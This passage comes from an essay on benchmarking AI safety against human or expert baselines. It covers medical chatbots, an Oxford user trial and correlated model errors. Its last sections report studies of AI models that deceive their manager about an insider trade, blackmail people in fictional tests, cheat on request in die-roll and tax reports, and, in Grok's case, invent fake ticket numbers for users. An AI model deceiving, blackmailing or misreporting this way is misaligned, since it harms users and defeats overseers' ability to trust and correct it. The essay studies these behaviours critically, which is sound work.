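But "do nothing" is a low bar, and the primary care physicians who sent in the benchmark's cases would presumably have done something while waiting for an answer. The researchers also caution that their harm rates describe how plans score against a rubric on selected cases, not how often real patients come to harm.

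Comparing a system with doing nothing can also make avoidable failures seem acceptable. The model with severe errors in 24.6% of cases does better than doing nothing, but it makes them more than eight times as often as the best system. If a hospital can choose either system, the relevant comparison is between the two. A developer who knows about a dangerous flaw and could easily fix it also can't justify leaving it in by pointing to patients who get no care. The comparison with doing nothing helps show whether patients are better off with the system than without it, but it doesn't show that the developer took reasonable care.

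A system's users would have done different things without it, and some may use it instead of seeing a doctor. In an invented example, serious harm follows in 40 of every 1,000 cases if the patient does nothing, 20 if the patient follows the system's advice and 10 if the patient sees a doctor. If a share $s$ of the users would otherwise have seen a doctor and the rest would have done nothing, the rate of harm without the system is

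$$10s + 40(1-s) = 40 - 30s$$

per 1,000. The system reduces total harm as long as this is more than 20, which means that fewer than two-thirds of its users have given up a doctor. Even then, the patients who did so have twice the risk they would have had. An evaluator therefore has to find out what users would have done otherwise, and a comparison with experts can't provide that information.

### The Oxford trial

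*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with the search engines many people would otherwise use, in a randomized trial of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants each read one or two medical scenarios and imagined being the patient at home. They chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

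The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. There was no significant difference in how well they chose a course of action. Each group gave 600 answers, so a rough 95% interval extends five or six percentage points either side of the observed difference. The models might therefore have helped a little with this choice, but a large benefit is unlikely.

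Much of the models' knowledge was missing from the participants' answers. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. When a model did suggest a relevant condition, participants often didn't use the suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were relevant, so people without medical training had to choose between them.

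The models were also inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to be right. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. Answer length can't explain the gap in choosing a course of action, because everyone had to pick one option.

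The participants weren't ill, and the trial took place in 2024 with models that are now far behind the best. Newer models may ask better questions, so these percentages aren't a good estimate of how people would do with a current chatbot. The trial is more useful as evidence that a model's score on complete written cases can differ greatly from the results its users get. Doctors ask about symptoms that a patient didn't think to mention, and matching doctors on written cases doesn't show that a model can do this.

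Tests without real users would not have revealed the problem. Some models scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. The simulated patients did better than the real users, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real users would find difficult. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, argues in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. The comparison is apt for a system that gives medical advice to the public, though a trial for every minor update would be impractical.

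### Measuring people and AI together

Comparisons with experts usually treat the person and the system as rivals, even when they will work together. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that evaluators should instead measure how much safer people become with the system's help. The paper responds to a benchmark of laboratory safety that judged AI models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, the share that both miss is

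$$0.20 \times 0.30 = 6\%$$

so the two together catch 94%, although the AI is worse than the researcher.

When a person will check the system's work, the evaluation should measure how well the two perform together. A system that is worse than experts may still make their work safer, and one that matches experts may add nothing if it misses the same hazards.

The calculation is optimistic, though, because it assumes independent errors, and some hazards are probably hard for both the researcher and the AI. If the AI misses half of the hazards that the researcher misses, the two together miss 10% of all hazards. The calculation also assumes that the researcher stays alert and acts on every correct warning. If she stops looking because the AI is checking, the share of missed hazards rises to 30%, compared with the 20% she would miss alone. Radpour describes this over-reliance as the most dangerous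 case, but leaves it out of the worked figures.

In the Oxford trial, people with a model were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. Multiplying the two miss rates cannot predict this result, because the product is never higher than the person's own miss rate. In the NOHARM physician study, however, AI assistance improved the doctors' plans. An AI's effect on human safety therefore depends on the task and the people, and the most reliable way to measure it is to randomly assign people to work with or without the system.

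### One flaw in a million conversations

A system that matches experts also matches their failure rate, which may not be acceptable. In the radiation oncology study, physicians judged 13% of the specialists' answers potentially harmful. Hospitals can tolerate specialists' mistakes partly because pharmacists, nurses and other doctors catch some of them before they reach a patient. A chatbot that gives the same share of harmful answers directly to patients may do more damage.

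The kind of error matters as well as the rate. In an invented example, people have a million conversations about their health, spread evenly over 1,000 topics. If 1,000 experts handle 1,000 conversations each, every expert makes one dangerous mistake, which could be on any topic. If a model handles all the conversations, it always gives dangerous advice about painkillers for people with kidney disease but safe advice on everything else. In total, the experts give dangerous advice 1,000 times, and so does the model, a rate of 0.1% in both cases.

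| | 1,000 experts | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies in a million conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk for a kidney patient who asks about painkillers | 0.1% | 100% |
| Risk that a second opinion repeats the mistake | 0.1% or less | 100% |
| Chance of finding an error in 30 answers on each of 100 random topics | 95% | 10% |

The model's errors all affect the same group of patients, and asking it again doesn't protect them. But a patient who gets bad advice from one expert will almost certainly get better advice from another.

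The model's flaw is also easier to miss. Suppose an evaluator picks 100 topics at random and collects 30 expert answers and 30 model answers on each, or 3,000 of each kind. The chance of finding at least one expert error is $1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$. The evaluator will find the model's flaw only if painkillers for kidney patients are among the 100 topics, which has a 10% chance. In the other 90% of cases, the model gets a perfect score and usually looks safer than the experts, although the two are equally dangerous on average. If the evaluator instead drew 3,000 conversations at random from the full million, the chance of finding an error would be 95% for both.

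One advantage of a repeated flaw is that the developer can fix it for everyone at once. If someone notices the problem after the first 100,000 conversations, a fix could prevent about 900 of the 1,000 dangerous replies. Correcting one expert's mistake would leave the other 999 mistakes uncorrected.

But somebody has to notice the pattern, and each user sees only their own conversation. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of reported incidents, describes how xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly misled people who had submitted corrections to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. For months, Grok invented review queues, ticket numbers and deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, although it had no access to any such process. A person with one ticket number would have had little reason to suspect that it was fake. Incident reports like this can't show how often a behaviour occurs, but they can reveal a flaw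 that a test missed.

Another safeguard is to have a different system check the answers. In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues found that models' plans scored 2.6 percentage points higher when the final reviewer checked another company's model than when it checked its own work. Different models probably miss partly different errors, but the final reviewer's quality mattered more than whether it came from another company.

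The total number of errors also rises if AI makes advice so easy to get that people ask for much more of it. The amount of good advice rises too, so this isn't necessarily bad. Whether the extra conversations do more good than harm again depends on what people would have done without them.

### Behaviour without an expert baseline

Some unsafe behaviour is not caused by a lack of expertise. For example, an AI agent might hide its actions from its supervisor or do something it has no permission to do. We can measure how often doctors miss a diagnosis, but there is no comparable "expert" rate of deceiving a supervisor.

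Researchers have mostly tested AI models for such behaviour without a human comparison. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, a model received an insider tip about a profitable stock trade. It made the trade even though management disapproved of insider trading, and then consistently hid the reason from its manager. Anthropic later tested whether models would blackmail someone in a fictional company to achieve a goal. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates from 79% for DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may behave very differently.

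Anthropic compares this behaviour to a trusted employee starting to work against the company. It also calls the scenarios artificial stress tests, and thinks none of them is likely to occur in exactly that form. We therefore can't infer from the rates how often models would blackmail people in real use, or whether an employee in the same position would have behaved better.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise many studies of AI deception for lacking control conditions. They point out that the blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and left it no other way to achieve its goal. They also argue that perfect behaviour isn't an adequate null hypothesis, because models' outputs vary at random and can be imperfect without any hidden motive.

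A control condition could use the same conflict with a harmless cover story. In an example from Summerfield and colleagues, a model is told to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If its choice of dessert varies as much as its choice between finishing a task and shutting down, its failures to shut down may just be a reaction to conflicting instructions. People could serve as another control. If most people who played the AI's part in the blackmail scenario also sent the threat, we would learn more about the scenario than about the models.

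In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same instructions. Participants wrote instructions for an agent to report the results of ten die rolls, and earned more money for higher reported numbers. In a second experiment, the agent reported their income for tax. Some participants asked for maximum cheating, such as reporting a six every time. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of these requests, although they earned more if they complied. The four models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment.

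This is good evidence that those models were more willing than people to cheat on request. The difference remained in the die-roll experiment when the researchers swapped the instructions written for people with those written for machines. But the stakes were small, and the models are now old. The study also measured obedience to a dishonest request, not whether a model would deceive its own supervisor without being asked. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the request greatly reduced the models' cheating, so the rates also depend on how the developer sets up the system.

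Even a reliable estimate of how often people act dishonestly would do little to justify dishonesty in an AI system. The best argument to the contrary is that companies already accept some risk of dishonest employees, and control it with audits and by requiring two people to approve large payments. If an AI agent were dishonest less often than the employee it replaced, the company might be safer overall.

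However, we tolerate some missed diagnoses because even the best doctors can't avoid them, while an agent usually doesn't need rare skill to stay within its permissions or report honestly what it did. Companies' controls also rely on employees making independent decisions. Suppose, in another invented example, that 1% of employees would approve a fraudulent payment. If they decide independently, requiring two approvals reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000. If both approvals come from copies of the same model, the second may add no protection, because whatever led the first copy to approve the payment will probably lead the second to approve it too.

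Developers can set a maximum acceptable rate of deception based on how much damage it could cause and how likely other safeguards are to stop it. They don't have to prove that a model will never deceive anyone, which no finite test could do. The human rate is still useful for checking whether a scenario pushes almost anyone towards bad behaviour, but it shouldn't determine the maximum for the model.

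Evaluators can use an agent's permissions as the standard for judging whether it exceeded its authority. Tang and colleagues judged the phone agents against a written rule about what they could do without asking the user again. If a user asks only for a draft of a message, an agent that sends it has exceeded its authority, even if many human assistants would have sent it.
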